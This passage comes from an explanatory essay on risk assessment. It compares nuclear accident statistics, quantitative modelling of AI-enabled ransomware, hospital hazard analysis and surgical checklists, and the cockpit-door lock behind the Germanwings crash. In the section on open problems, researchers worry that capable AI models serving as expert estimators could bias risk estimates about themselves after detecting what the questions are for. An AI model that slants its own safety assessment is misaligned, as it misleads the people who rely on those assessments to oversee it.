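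- Chernobyl had a very different design, which is a reason to leave it out. Fermi 1 near Detroit and Saint-Laurent in France suffered partial melting in one or more fuel assemblies, which is a reason to put them in if the question is how often cores are damaged at all.
- The date matters too. In March 2011, reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years, so the rate stood at one accident in 4,800. By 2025, with no new accidents, it had fallen to one in 6,700.

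Even if everyone agreed to count three accidents in 20,000 reactor-years, a standard 90% interval for the underlying rate would run from about one accident in 24,000 reactor-years to one in 2,600. Regulators also required better instruments and training after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, so the record of earlier reactors may be a poor guide to today's accident rate.

The industry's early defenders were too confident. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study's mean result was most likely 12 times too high, and at worst too low by a factor of less than four. If meltdowns had really been 12 times rarer than predicted, the chance of three accidents in 20,000 reactor-years would be about 1 in 10,000. The observed rate is three times the prediction, within the firm's worst case but far from its best guess. Even this firm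 thought the study's error bars were too small by a factor of 13. *WASH-1400* (1981), an article in *Nuclear Technology* that pooled experience from commercial and US Navy reactors, went further and concluded that the predicted rate could not be too low.

It took decades of reactor operation to learn this much about a prediction made in 1975. An AI company may replace its model several times a year, so experience with one version is only partial evidence about the next.

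### Why AI needs a different version

Engineers can estimate how often a power network will fail by combining the failure rates of its generators, transformers and breakers. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, explain that this method doesn't work for a modern AI model because the model has no separate components with known failure rates and may fail in ways its designers did not anticipate. They compare the problem to assessing a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. Koessler and Schuett write that fault trees and event trees may be too simple on their own, because catastrophic AI risks also involve economic and political forces.

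Shared causes of failure are likely to be common in AI products. Suppose the bank from earlier sections uses one copy of an AI model to approve payments and a second copy to check them. If each misses one fraud in 1,000, both will probably miss more than the one in a million expected from independent failures, because wording that gets a fraud past the first copy will probably get it past the second. A different supplier's model would be a better check, though the two models may have been trained on much of the same data. A limit on payment size fails for different reasons than either model does.

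Wisakanto and colleagues keep the structure of the nuclear method but replace precise probabilities with wide bands, usually covering a factor of ten. Assessors work through a system's capabilities, its knowledge, the tools and access it has, and the parts of society it could affect. They then trace how each might lead to harm, and write down their evidence and assumptions. For misuse, the calculation might be

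$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{capability exists}) \times P(\text{misuse} \mid \text{exists}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{misuse})$$

Suppose a capability certainly exists, the yearly chance of misuse is between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and the chance that misuse leads to disaster is between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100. Multiplying these gives a yearly chance of disaster between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. That range is too wide to set an insurance premium, but it could be enough to decide whether the scenario deserves more work.

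*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) looks at five industries, including nuclear power, aviation and finance. All five combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against certain events. AI developers cannot yet offer many such guarantees, because they do not understand their models well enough.

### A ransomware model, number by number

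The most detailed published attempt to quantify an AI risk concerns cybercrime. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) describes the general method. An analyst chooses a scenario, breaks it into measurable factors and estimates the harm without AI. The analyst then picks test scores that indicate what an AI model can do, asks experts how much a model with those scores would change each factor, and combines the answers by simulation. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies this method to nine kinds of cyberattack.

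The fullest example involves criminal groups of about ten people. A group breaks into a company with annual revenue of $10 million to $50 million through a flaw in internet-facing software. It copies the company's data, encrypts the originals and demands a ransom. The expected yearly damage without AI is the number of groups multiplied by the attacks per group, the chance of success and the damage from each success.

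Murray and colleagues estimated the number of groups at about 10. They started from LockBit, a large ransomware operation that once had about 190 affiliates (criminals who use its software and share the proceeds), and guessed that the eight main operations have 700 affiliates in total. They assumed that about 200 of these are ten-person groups and that 40% of those attack companies of this size. They narrowed this down using published surveys, which suggested that about 40% both steal and encrypt data and that 29% of attacks start with a software flaw.

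The model uses **200 attacks per group a year**. Nobody publishes this figure, so they estimated 150 from the hours of work an attack takes, 350 from records of successful attacks, and 400 from the income a group would need to stay motivated. They chose 200, giving the most weight to the first estimate. The two higher estimates assumed that about 10% of attacks succeed, but the model's own success rate is 6.4%, which would raise them to about 550 and 625.

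**Chance of success: 6.4%.** The group has to complete nine uncertain steps:

| Step | Best estimate | Plausible range | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break in through the flaw | 60% | 25–90% | Judgement |
| Run malicious code | 50% | 20–90% | Surveys of security software, and judgement |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% | 25–90% | Low use of extra login checks at medium-sized firms |
| Find valuable systems | 85% | 70–95% | Judgement |
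| Spread to other machines | 65% | 50–80% | UK figures on how firms store backups |
| Collect data | 90% | 75–95% | A report that 17% of small firms encrypt data |
| Keep remote control | 90% | 80–100% | Judgement |
| Send the data out | 85% | 70–90% | Judgement |
| Encrypt files and prevent recovery | 80% | 60–90% | A report that 58% of backups fail during recovery |

Multiplying the best estimates gives 6.4%. Using the bottom of every step's range gives 0.1%, and using the top gives 43%.

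Murray and colleagues estimated the **damage** at about $0.8 million. A survey by the security company Sophos put recovery costs at $638,000 for firms with 100 to 250 employees, which they rounded to $650,000. They added $165,000 for ransom, assuming that 30% of victims pay an average of $550,000. To get that average, they assumed that another Sophos figure, $106,000, was a median and scaled it up.

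The total is

$$10 \times 200 \times 0.064 \times \$0.8\text{ million} \approx \$102\text{ million a year}$$

Murray and colleagues checked part of this against outside data. If all of the roughly 3,000 people in the business earned as much as the members of these ten groups, victims would pay about $600 million a year in ransom. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, counted $813 million in payments in 2024. The two figures are reassuringly close, but ransom makes up only a fifth of the $102 million.

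The model's structure can be useful even if its total is wrong. Because the model multiplies its factors, halving the chance of any step halves the expected damage. A company could therefore compare the cost of faster software updates, which make break-ins harder, with the cost of offline backups, which make recovery easier. It would need to know how much each measure changes the step it targets, but that is easier to estimate than the worldwide cost of ransomware.

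### Adding AI to the model

To estimate the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues used two sets of hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity specialists they invited agreed to take part. For each factor, the specialists estimated what would happen if criminals had an AI model that could solve tests up to a given difficulty. They discussed their answers and then estimated again.

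The tests were a poor match for some factors. Murray and colleagues tied the success of ransom negotiations to Cybench, a set of technical puzzles, because neither set of tests covered persuasion.

Modeling one ransomware attack required 50 estimates from each specialist, so for the other eight attacks Murray and colleagues had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five different experts. Claude also made estimates for the ransomware attack, and its probabilities were within 6% of the specialists' on average. But its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and the specialists' estimates of the increase in total damage were sometimes more than ten times as large as Claude's.

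With the AI's estimates, the most likely yearly damage from the ransomware scenario was about $103 million if criminals used the best models of October 2025, and $196 million if they used a model that could solve all the tests. The $103 million is the peak of a lopsided distribution that runs from $9 million to $1.7 billion, with an average well above the peak. It is therefore not comparable to the $102 million figure without AI, which comes from multiplying single best guesses.

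In two of the nine scenarios, spying by the most capable states and ransomware attacks on large companies, the AI models of 2025 unexpectedly appeared to make attacks *less* damaging. The simulated experts sometimes argued that AI tools would hinder the attackers. They also tended to give narrower ranges than the original estimates, which cut off the highest damage estimates and lowered the average. Some of the apparent drop therefore came from how the AI expressed uncertainty rather than from any view about crime.

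Murray and colleagues rightly recommend against basing decisions on the exact figures. Their main reason for publishing the figures is that critics can say which number they dispute, which they couldn't do if the report only called the risk "significant". For example, someone who thinks there are 40 such groups rather than 10 can change that number and see the total rise to about $410 million.

### Giving imagined disasters to underwriters

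The ransomware model starts from a crime with a long history. For disasters with no such history, *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) suggests that one team write detailed scenarios and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate their probabilities and losses.

They take the idea from a US government programme that covers terrorism insurance. The programme gave insurers a scenario in which a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium at a named street corner in Atlanta, at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, with a light wind from the southwest. Insurers had to estimate property damage, lost business and workers' medical claims. The detail lets an insurer look up which of its customers are under the cloud, which it could not do if it were told only that "terrorists use a radioactive weapon".

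The basic insurance model adds up the losses from however many disasters happen by time $t$:

$$X(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{N(t)} Z_i$$

Here $N(t)$ is the number of disasters and $Z_i$ is the loss from each. If a disaster happens on average once in 200 years and costs $2 billion, the expected loss is $10 million a year. Carpenter and colleagues divide disasters into those nobody has imagined, those somebody has imagined but nobody has seen, and those that have happened. An estimate based only on past losses covers just the last group. Writing scenarios moves disasters out of the first group, so underwriters can at least try to price them.

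One worry is that detailed scenarios will inflate the probabilities, as they did in Tetlock's experiment, where experts who worked through many of them gave probabilities that added up to far more than 100%. Carpenter and colleagues want to keep the writers and the underwriters independent, which should help, since the people who set the probabilities will not be attached to the stories. They also expect underwriting to reduce exaggerated fears as well as draw attention to neglected ones. But they support the process with a mathematical argument, and an underwriter pricing the first disaster of its kind has no claims history to consult. A trial could give the same scenarios to several underwriting teams and measure how much their prices differ.

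### What remains unsolved

In 2026, 22 specialists met to discuss what stands in the way of better AI risk models. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, describe the results. (Malcolm Murray, who led the ransomware work, is one of the co-authors, so this is partly self-criticism.)

One problem is the AI equivalent of the two pumps. Most current models treat their factors as independent, but an AI model that is good at writing malicious code is probably also good at hiding it. Suppose an attack has nine steps, and there is an even chance that the attacker's AI is strong or weak. A strong one completes each step 90% of the time and a weak one 10%, so the average for each step is 50%. Multiplying the averages gives $0.5^9$, or 0.2%. The true chance of completing the attack is

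$$0.5 \times 0.9^9 + 0.5 \times 0.1^9 \approx 19\%$$

which is about a hundred times higher. The ransomware model avoids some of this error, because experts estimated each step on the assumption that the previous one had succeeded, and each run of the simulation took all its numbers from a single expert. Modelling every connection is rarely practical, though. Ten factors have 45 pairs, and for most of them nobody has data.

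The ransomware model's estimate could be too high because it assumes that criminals have unrestricted use of AI and that companies do not respond by improving their defences. But the nine scenarios cover only part of cybercrime, and workshop participants thought that many current methods in effect give a lower bound on total risk. A lower bound can help a company choose between defences but cannot establish that a product is safe enough to release.

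Nobody has tested these models against the catastrophes they describe, because the catastrophes have not happened. Jackson and colleagues suggest partial checks, such as varying each input to see whether the conclusions still hold. Data on ordinary cybercrime allow a further test. Murray and colleagues point out in their paper on the general method that if a model predicts AI will multiply damages by ten and yearly losses do not change, someone should find out why.

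When AI models serve as experts, the system being assessed may contribute to its own assessment, a problem the nuclear industry never had. Jackson and colleagues worry that more capable models could give biased estimates, perhaps because they detect what the questions are for. The researchers would rather combine AI estimates with human oversight than ban them, because few people understand both AI and a field such as biological weapons.

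They also recommend building several models with different assumptions, as weather forecasters do. Two models might produce estimates of yearly ransomware damage that differ tenfold but both predict that offline backups would prevent more of it than staff training. A company could then buy the backups without working out which estimate is right.

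## Hospital hazard analysis and the surgical checklist

Hospitals can learn from their failures much faster than the nuclear industry because they repeat the same procedures so often. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, cite an estimate of 234 million operations a year worldwide. In rich countries, 4 to 8 of every 1,000 surgical inpatients die. A group of hospitals can therefore introduce a new practice, count deaths before and after, and have some evidence within a year of whether it helped.

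The two hospital practices that matter most here are hazard analysis, a method for listing and scoring possible failures, and the surgical checklist. Researchers have checked whether different teams get the same results from hazard analysis and whether fewer patients die when hospitals introduce the checklist.

### How failure mode and effects analysis works

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) goes through a process step by step and asks how each step could fail, which is the opposite direction from a fault tree. Aerospace and car companies used FMEA widely, and hospitals began using it in the early 1990s. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, describe the usual procedure:

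1. The hospital chooses a high-risk process, such as giving patients a powerful antibiotic.
2. It assembles a team from several professions.
3. The team draws the process as a flowchart and lists how each step could fail, with causes and effects.
4. The team scores each failure, usually from 1 to 10, for severity ($S$), occurrence ($O$) and detectability ($D$). A high detectability score means that staff would probably *not* notice the failure in time. Multiplying the three gives a "risk priority number".
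5. The team recommends changes, normally starting with the highest numbers.

$$\text{RPN} = S \times O \times D$$

Two very different hazards can get the same number. The scores below come from Shebl and colleagues, and the hazards are invented:

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detectability | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient gets a dose an hour late | 3 | 8 | 8 | 192 |
| Patient gets ten times the right dose | 8 | 3 | 8 | 192 |

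If the team raises each severity score by one point, the late dose rises to 256 and the overdose only to 216. The late dose, which is a nuisance, then ranks above the overdose, which could kill someone.

The scores are ranks, and multiplying ranks has no clear meaning. On the scale the hospital teams used, an occurrence score of 5 meant once every six months and a 9 meant once every three or four days. A failure that moves from 5 to 9 happens about 50 times as often, but its risk priority number rises by only 80%. Expected loss has its own faults, but it multiplies actual probabilities by the size of the losses.

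### Two teams analyse the same antibiotics

In 2009, Shebl and colleagues recruited a team at each of two teaching hospitals in the same English health service trust. Each team carried out its own FMEA on the use of vancomycin and gentamicin, two antibiotics that need careful monitoring. Each listed about 50 possible failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists.

In *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?*, an essay for medical laboratories, Westgard (2012) compares the rest of the two teams' results. One team's risk priority numbers added up to 1,165 and the other's to 4,518. The teams did not agree on the five most urgent failures. Together they made 56 different recommendations, 9 of which appeared on both teams' lists. A hospital would have spent its money quite differently depending on which team it relied on.

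The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many failures both teams missed. The second team found 17 of the first team's 50 failures, or 34%. If it also found 34% of all the other failures, its own 50 imply a total of about 147. The two teams found 83 between them, leaving about 64 that neither listed. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches, but its assumptions are shaky here. Some failures are easier to think of than others, which would make the true total higher than the estimate. The teams may also have described the same failure in different words, which would make it lower. Still, having two teams makes it possible to estimate the size of Kaplan and Garrick's entry for scenarios nobody has thought of.

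Both teams left out at least one important failure, a patient not getting a dose at all. When Shebl and colleagues searched three years of the hospitals' incident reports, they found 22 relevant incidents, and 7 of them were missed doses, more than any other type. The teams had listed the kinds of failure behind 13 of the 22. Staff don't report every incident, so these counts are a poor measure of how often things go wrong, but anyone who had read the reports before the meetings would have put missed doses on the list.

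In the teams' defense, they worked at different hospitals, so some of their hazards may really have differed, and only 14 people took part. Their flowcharts also matched what a researcher saw while following pharmacists on the wards for two weeks. FMEA seems decent for helping staff understand a process together but poor for deciding which failure to fix first. It also takes a lot of staff time. Franklin, Shebl and Barber, whom Westgard quotes, found that published hospital FMEAs took an average of eight people eight meetings of an hour and a half, or 96 hours of staff time. They knew of no evidence that the results were valid and reliable.

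### The checklist's first trial

In FMEA, people imagine failures, whereas the World Health Organization's surgical checklist reminds them to do things they already know they should do. It has 19 items, which the team confirms aloud at three points. Before the anaesthetic, staff check the patient's identity and allergies. Before the first cut, everyone gives their name and role, and the team confirms that any antibiotics the patient needs were given within the past hour. Before the patient leaves the room, a nurse confirms that no needles or sponges are missing.

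Haynes and colleagues tested the checklist in 2007 and 2008 at eight hospitals, in cities including Seattle, London and Ifakara in Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced it and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with a major complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. Britain's National Health Service launched a nationwide programme within weeks of the results.

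At some hospitals it is easy to see how the checklist could have helped. At one, the share of patients who got antibiotics at the right time rose from 30% to 96%, and infections of the surgical wound fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. The effect is harder to explain at another hospital, where staff were already carrying out all six measured safety steps for 94% of patients and that figure did not change. Yet complications there fell from 11.6% to 7.0%, and deaths from 1.0% to none. The introductions and briefings may have helped, but the researchers could not measure how often those took place. Something else at the hospital may have improved, or the fall in deaths (from about five) may have been partly luck.

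### Ontario makes it compulsory to report

In July 2010, the Canadian province of Ontario began requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three months of operations before each of 101 hospitals adopted a checklist (109,341 operations) with three months afterwards (106,370 operations).

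Adjusted for differences between patients, the death rate was 0.71% before hospitals adopted the checklist (95% interval 0.66 to 0.76) and 0.65% after (0.60 to 0.70). The odds of death were 9% lower, with an interval from 20% lower to 3% higher, so the fall was not statistically significant. The complication rate fell only slightly, from 3.86% to 3.82%.

The checklist may still have had an effect, and a 20% reduction in deaths would justify two minutes of a surgeon's time. But these results are hard to reconcile with the first trial. About 755 patients in the second period would have died at the old rate, and about 400 if the checklist had worked as well as it seemed to in the eight hospitals. The adjusted rate implies about 690 deaths.

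The study made some people angry. In Longwoods' *I want the Safe Surgery Checklist to be used in my operation!*, two leaders of the first trial's Toronto site and two Scottish health officials argued that Urbach and colleagues had measured results before staff had learned to use the checklist properly. They also thought that Ontario's many low-risk operations had hidden a benefit for sicker patients. The data don't support this second argument very well. The death rate after emergency operations fell from 4.51% to 4.12%, about the same 9% relative drop as for everyone else, and this drop wasn't statistically significant either.

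The critics also wrote that, at a "93% confidence level", 70 people had died because hospitals did not use the checklist. This misreads the study's P value of 0.07, which means that a gap at least this large would appear about 7% of the time if the checklist did nothing. It does not mean there is a 93% chance that the checklist saves lives.

### Trials with random assignment

Both studies compared patients before and after a change, so anything else that changed at the same time could have affected the results. Two later trials used random assignment to deal with this.

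Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (2015), ran a "stepped wedge" trial at two Norwegian hospitals, in which five surgical specialties started using the checklist one after another in random order. While some specialties were using it, others had not yet started, which helps separate the checklist's effect from general improvement over time. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5% in operations where staff completed all three parts of the checklist.

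The 11.5% rate excludes 820 operations in which staff skipped some or all of the checklist. Including them gives a rate of 12.4%, a fall of 7.5 percentage points (5.5 to 9.5). This comparison is fairer, and the drop is still large. But the two figures imply a complication rate of about 15% in the 820 operations, well below the original 19.9%. A partly completed checklist may help too, but the mix of operations had also changed. Orthopaedic surgery, which had far fewer complications than heart surgery, made up 33% of operations before the checklist and 55% of those with a completed one. Haugen and colleagues adjusted for this and still found a clear benefit, but adjustment is limited with only five specialties.

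*Implementation of a Surgical Safety Checklist and Postoperative Outcomes* (Chaudhary, Varma and colleagues, 2015) reports a trial that randomly assigned 700 patients at one hospital in India to surgery with or without a modified checklist. Fewer patients died in the checklist group. The patients did not know their group, but the staff did and could have taken more care with the checklist group in other ways.

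The table compares deaths per 1,000 patients. The intervals are rough calculations from the published figures, except for Norway's, which the researchers reported.

| Study | Without checklist | With checklist | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues, eight countries | 15 | 8 | 7 fewer (2 to 12 fewer) |
| Urbach and colleagues, Ontario | 7.1 | 6.5 | 0.6 fewer (1.3 fewer to 0.1 more) |
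| Haugen and colleagues, Norway | 16 | 10 | 5 fewer (13 fewer to 2 more) |
| Chaudhary and colleagues, India | 100 | 57 | 43 fewer (3 to 83 fewer) |

(Norway's difference is 5 rather than 6 because of rounding.)

*Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* (de Jager, McKenna and colleagues, 2016), a wider review of 25 studies of the checklist, found the same inconsistency. Complications fell significantly in 10 of the 20 studies that measured them, and deaths in 4 of 18. No study in a developed country found a significant fall in deaths, while 75% of those in developing countries did. The contrast may be slightly less clear than these figures suggest, because the review's table lists the first trial's fall in deaths from 1.0% to none under Jordan, but Haynes and colleagues placed that hospital in a high-income country.

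### Why the results differ

The weak design of before-and-after studies is probably part of the explanation. Staff at the first eight hospitals knew they were in a study of surgical safety, and people often work more carefully when they think someone is watching. Haynes and colleagues found that an observer in the operating room made no difference to the result, but this does not rule out a general effect of being in the study. Ontario's hospitals were not in an experiment, but Urbach and colleagues also used a before-and-after design, so the design cannot be the whole explanation. Surgery tends to get safer over time, which should have made the checklist look better in Ontario than it was.

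Some studies have another bias, because staff tend to skip the checklist when a patient is in danger. *Compliance and completeness of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, a 2026 audit of a neurosurgical centre in Nepal, reports that staff had not filled it in for 38% of emergency operations. Urbach and colleagues describe a Dutch hospital where patients with a fully completed checklist had 77% lower odds of death than patients from before its introduction. Patients whose teams did not complete the checklist at all had 57% higher odds of death than those earlier patients. Neither of those two groups benefited from the checklist, so the difference between them must come from something else, most likely how sick they were. The same difference in sickness would make completed checklists look more effective than they are. This bias does not affect the first trial much, because Haynes and colleagues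 counted every eligible patient whether or not staff had used the checklist.

Baseline risk matters too, because halving a death rate of 1.5% saves more than twice as many lives per 1,000 patients as halving one of 0.7%. But a low death rate cannot explain why Ontario's rate did not halve. Existing practice is more relevant, because reminders do little for a team that rarely forgets a step. *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014) points out that North American hospitals had monitored patients' oxygen during surgery for decades, and that accreditors had long required them to mark the surgical site.

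The remaining explanation is that Ontario's hospitals adopted the checklist without really carrying it out. After June 2010 they reported using it in at least 98% of operations, but nobody audited the figures. Lucian Leape of Harvard considered such high compliance unlikely, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. One of the critics, a former surgeon-in-chief at Urbach's institution, recalled that colleagues had to keep reminding some surgeons there to take the checklist seriously. A nurse can tick every box while the surgeon is not paying attention. This may well have happened often, but the Ontario data cannot show how often because they record completed checklists, not what people did in the operating room.

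### When staff do more of the right things and outcomes don't change

In *Outcomes of implementing a coaching-based WHO Safe Childbirth Checklist program in India*, Semrau, Hirschhorn and colleagues (2017) studied a similar checklist for births, and they did send observers. They randomly chose one health facility from each of 60 matched pairs in Uttar Pradesh to receive the checklist and eight months of coaching. The trial enrolled 157,689 women.

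After two months, birth attendants in the coached facilities carried out 73% of the recommended practices that observers measured, compared with 42% in the other facilities. But the mother died or had a serious complication, or the baby died, in 15.1% of births with the programme and 15.3% without it (relative risk 0.99, confidence interval 0.83 to 1.18).

The improvement may have been too small in the practices that mattered most. Even with coaching, staff followed proper hand hygiene in only 35% of births. *Does adherence to evidence-based practices during childbirth prevent perinatal mortality?*, a later analysis of 3,274 births from the same trial, found that each additional practice staff followed was associated with 18% lower odds of the baby dying (7% to 28%). That comparison was not randomised, and staff may manage to do more when a birth is going well.

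Checklist use also fell after the coaching ended. Four months later, staff were using the checklist at admission in 17% of births, down from 57%. So an organisation can adopt a practice and not carry it out, carry it out for a while and then stop, or carry it out without preventing the harm it was meant to prevent, and its record of completed forms will look much the same in all three cases.

### What this implies for an AI risk form

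None of these studies involved AI, so applying them to AI companies is an inference. Suppose a regulator requires the clinic company from earlier sections to complete a risk form before each release of its assistant. If Ontario is any guide, the regulator would learn very little from a 99% completion rate and would do better to check some of the answers. If the company claims on the form that it can withdraw a faulty model within an hour, someone could time a withdrawal on an ordinary day. The regulator should also look separately at urgent releases, since that is probably when staff will leave the form blank or fill it in afterwards.

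The form is most likely to help with known steps that people sometimes skip, such as repeating the dosing tests on the final version of the model rather than last week's. If every team already does this, a new box mostly adds paperwork. A form is much less likely to reveal a hazard that nobody has thought of. To find such hazards, the company could have two teams list possible failures separately, check how much the lists overlap, and compare both with customer complaints. At 96 hours per analysis, it would probably do this only for major releases. It should also keep the severity scores visible, so that a common but merely annoying error with a high overall score doesn't push a rare and deadly one down the list.

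An AI company with a dozen product teams could test the form by introducing it to the teams in random order, as the Norwegian hospitals did with their specialties, and counting wrong doses or withdrawn releases. That would show whether the form prevents common failures. The loss of every clinic's patient records is too rare to count this way, and a form that reduces wrong doses might do nothing to prevent it.

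## The locked cockpit door: accidents and deliberate harm

Surgeons sometimes skip a checklist, but nobody in the operating room is trying to defeat it. A cockpit door has to stop people who will look for a way past it. It also has to let someone in when a pilot collapses, but making it easier for a rescuer to open usually makes it easier for a hijacker too.

Before September 2001, some US airlines gave every crew member a cockpit key. This let flight attendants help a sick pilot, but an attacker could overpower an attendant and take the key, as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) noted in the Federal Register (2002). After hijackers seized four airliners on 11 September, Congress required doors that nobody could force open from the cabin and restricted who could hold a key, according to the Federal Register. Congress also told the FAA to issue the rule for existing aircraft without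 first asking for public comment. Business Travel News' *FAA Issues Cockpit Door Mandates* reported a deadline of 9 April 2003 for airlines and a cost of $12,000 to $17,000 per door. Other countries adopted similar rules.

### How the lock worked

The new doors still had to let rescuers in. BEA's *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016), the French air accident investigators' final report on the Germanwings crash, describes how that aircraft's lock worked. A crew member in the cabin could type an emergency code on a keypad. A buzzer then sounded in the cockpit for 15 seconds, and if nobody inside responded, the door unlocked for five seconds. A pilot inside could instead move a switch to LOCK, which kept the door shut and disabled the keypad for five minutes. The pilot could repeat this as often as necessary.

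| In the cockpit | At the keypad | What the pilot does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy pilot | Hijacker who has forced an attendant to reveal the code | Selects LOCK | Hijacker stays out |
| Unconscious pilot | Colleague | Nothing | Colleague gets in |
| Pilot who wants to crash | Colleague | Selects LOCK | Colleague stays out |

The lock can distinguish an unconscious pilot from a conscious one, but it can't distinguish the case in the first row from the case in the third because the keypad and switch receive the same inputs in both.

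### Germanwings flight 9525

On 24 March 2015, flight 9525 left Barcelona for Düsseldorf with 150 people on board. Half an hour after take-off, the captain left the co-pilot alone in the cockpit. Within 30 seconds the co-pilot set the autopilot to descend from 38,000 feet to 100 feet. Four minutes after the captain left, someone used the keypad to ask for entry. The cockpit recorder then picked up calls on the intercom, knocking, and finally violent blows on the door. Air traffic controllers called the aircraft 11 times and got no answer. It hit a mountainside in the French Alps about ten minutes after the descent began, killing everyone on board.

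On the flight to Barcelona that morning, the co-pilot had briefly selected an altitude of 100 feet several times while the captain was out of the cockpit. Nobody noticed, because the aircraft was already due to descend and French controllers' screens did not show the altitude a pilot had selected. BEA thought this might have been a rehearsal.

The co-pilot had suffered from severe depression in 2008 and 2009, and his medical certificate would have become invalid if it returned. From December 2014 he had symptoms, possibly of a psychotic depressive episode. Two weeks before the crash, a doctor recommended hospital treatment. Neither the doctors nor the co-pilot told the airline or the authorities. The system relied on pilots to report their own unfitness, and BEA pointed out that this is a weak safeguard when the illness affects a pilot's judgement and an honest report could end their career.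 The co-pilot had borrowed about €41,000 for his training and had no insurance against losing his future income.

BEA also found a problem with the numbers behind medical checks. Regulators commonly accept a pilot with up to a 1% yearly chance of sudden incapacitation, because a second pilot can take over. The standard calculation assumes that the second pilot prevents a crash in about 99 of every 100 cases in which a colleague collapses at a critical moment. But a captain behind a locked door prevents none. To keep the risk of a crash the same without that help, the acceptable chance would have to fall by a factor of 100:

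$$\frac{1\%}{100} = 0.01\%$$

BEA suggested a target of 0.01% for missing a mental disorder that could lead a pilot to deliberately endanger the aircraft. It conceded that the target might be hard to reach because psychiatrists cannot predict sudden psychosis and patients can hide their symptoms.

### What the designers had considered

According to the BEA, the people who wrote the door rules assumed the threat came from outside the cockpit. They allowed for a pilot falling ill, but a threat from inside was "not fully considered", either at first or when regulators later refined the rules. They also judged terrorism a greater danger than pilot suicide.

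They had evidence that pilots could be dangerous. In 1994 a Royal Air Maroc captain deliberately flew into the ground, killing 44 people. In 1999 a co-pilot left alone in an EgyptAir cockpit put the aircraft into a dive, and 217 people died, though investigators could not establish why he did it. A close precedent for the Germanwings crash followed in November 2013. A LAM Mozambique Airlines captain was alone in the cockpit when the aircraft was set to descend to the ground, and the recorder picked up repeated knocking on the door. All 33 people on board died. By the time of the Germanwings crash, the scenario was the kind that organisations describe and dismiss, rather than the kind nobody has thought of. BEA's wording does not make clear how far the original designers had discussed it.

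The stronger door may still have been the right choice. In 2012 a JetBlue captain became incoherent in flight and left the cockpit. He tried to use his code to get back in, but passengers restrained him while the co-pilot landed the plane with help from an off-duty captain. The LAM and Germanwings crashes killed 183 people, while the attacks of September 2001 killed almost 3,000. If the doors have prevented one attack on that scale, they have saved far more people than died in the two crashes. But nobody can count the hijackings the doors prevented, and passengers, who now fight back, might have stopped some of them without new doors.

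BEA considered letting crew members open the door with fingerprints, or having a pilot who leaves the cockpit take a key. Either would have given hijackers a new reason to capture a pilot. Moving the door behind the toilet would have let pilots use it without leaving the secure area, but left passengers with one fewer toilet. BEA still thought hijacking was the greater threat and recommended no change to the doors.

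### The two-person rule

Three days after the crash, the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recommended in *Authorised persons in the flight crew compartment* (2015) that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times or find an equivalent safeguard. The recommendation was temporary and not binding. When one pilot left the cockpit, a flight attendant would usually come in and could open the door in an emergency. BEA thought that another person's presence might also interrupt a suicidal pilot's narrowed thinking. It added that the rule could not remove the danger, because pilots had crashed aircraft with a colleague beside them, and that the rule let one more person into the cockpit.

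EASA's expert task force decided in July 2015 that the locks needed no immediate change. FlightGlobal reported that the task force decided this partly because it expected the two-person rule to limit misuse of the locks, but EASA weakened that rule a year later.

EASA's *Summary of survey results* (2016) covers 3,784 responses, 86% of them from individual pilots. To stop pilots from dominating the result, EASA analysed a smaller group of 268 that included every airline, authority and trade association that replied. Of these, 81 found the recommendation to keep two people in the cockpit effective and appropriate, and 165 did not. Respondents who saw new risks most often mentioned security. The survey shows that the rule was unpopular, but it did not measure whether the rule made flights safer. After the survey, in July 2016, EASA let each airline decide whether to keep the rule, based on its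 own risk assessment. SWISS, which like Germanwings belonged to the Lufthansa Group, later announced that it would drop the rule, according to 50SkyShades' *Swiss two persons in the cockpit rule to be abolished*.

EASA's *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026) reversed the decision in May 2026 and again recommended two people, though airlines can still persuade their national authority to accept an alternative. EASA wrote that the experience of airlines and countries with the rule had not revealed new risks that outweighed the danger of a locked-out pilot. Its stated aim this time was to prevent loss of control when a pilot left alone becomes incapacitated. EASA had introduced the rule after a deliberate crash but brought it back mainly to deal with accidents. An organisation that considers only one of these dangers may reject a safeguard that would be worth having if it considered both.

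### Attackers move and accidents don't

Suppose an organisation has two sites. Losing the first would cost it 100 million dollars, and losing the second would cost 60 million. One attacker strikes each year, succeeds half the time at either site, and wants to do as much damage as possible. The expected loss from an attack is $0.5 \times 100 = 50$ million dollars at the first site and 30 million at the second, so the attacker chooses the first.

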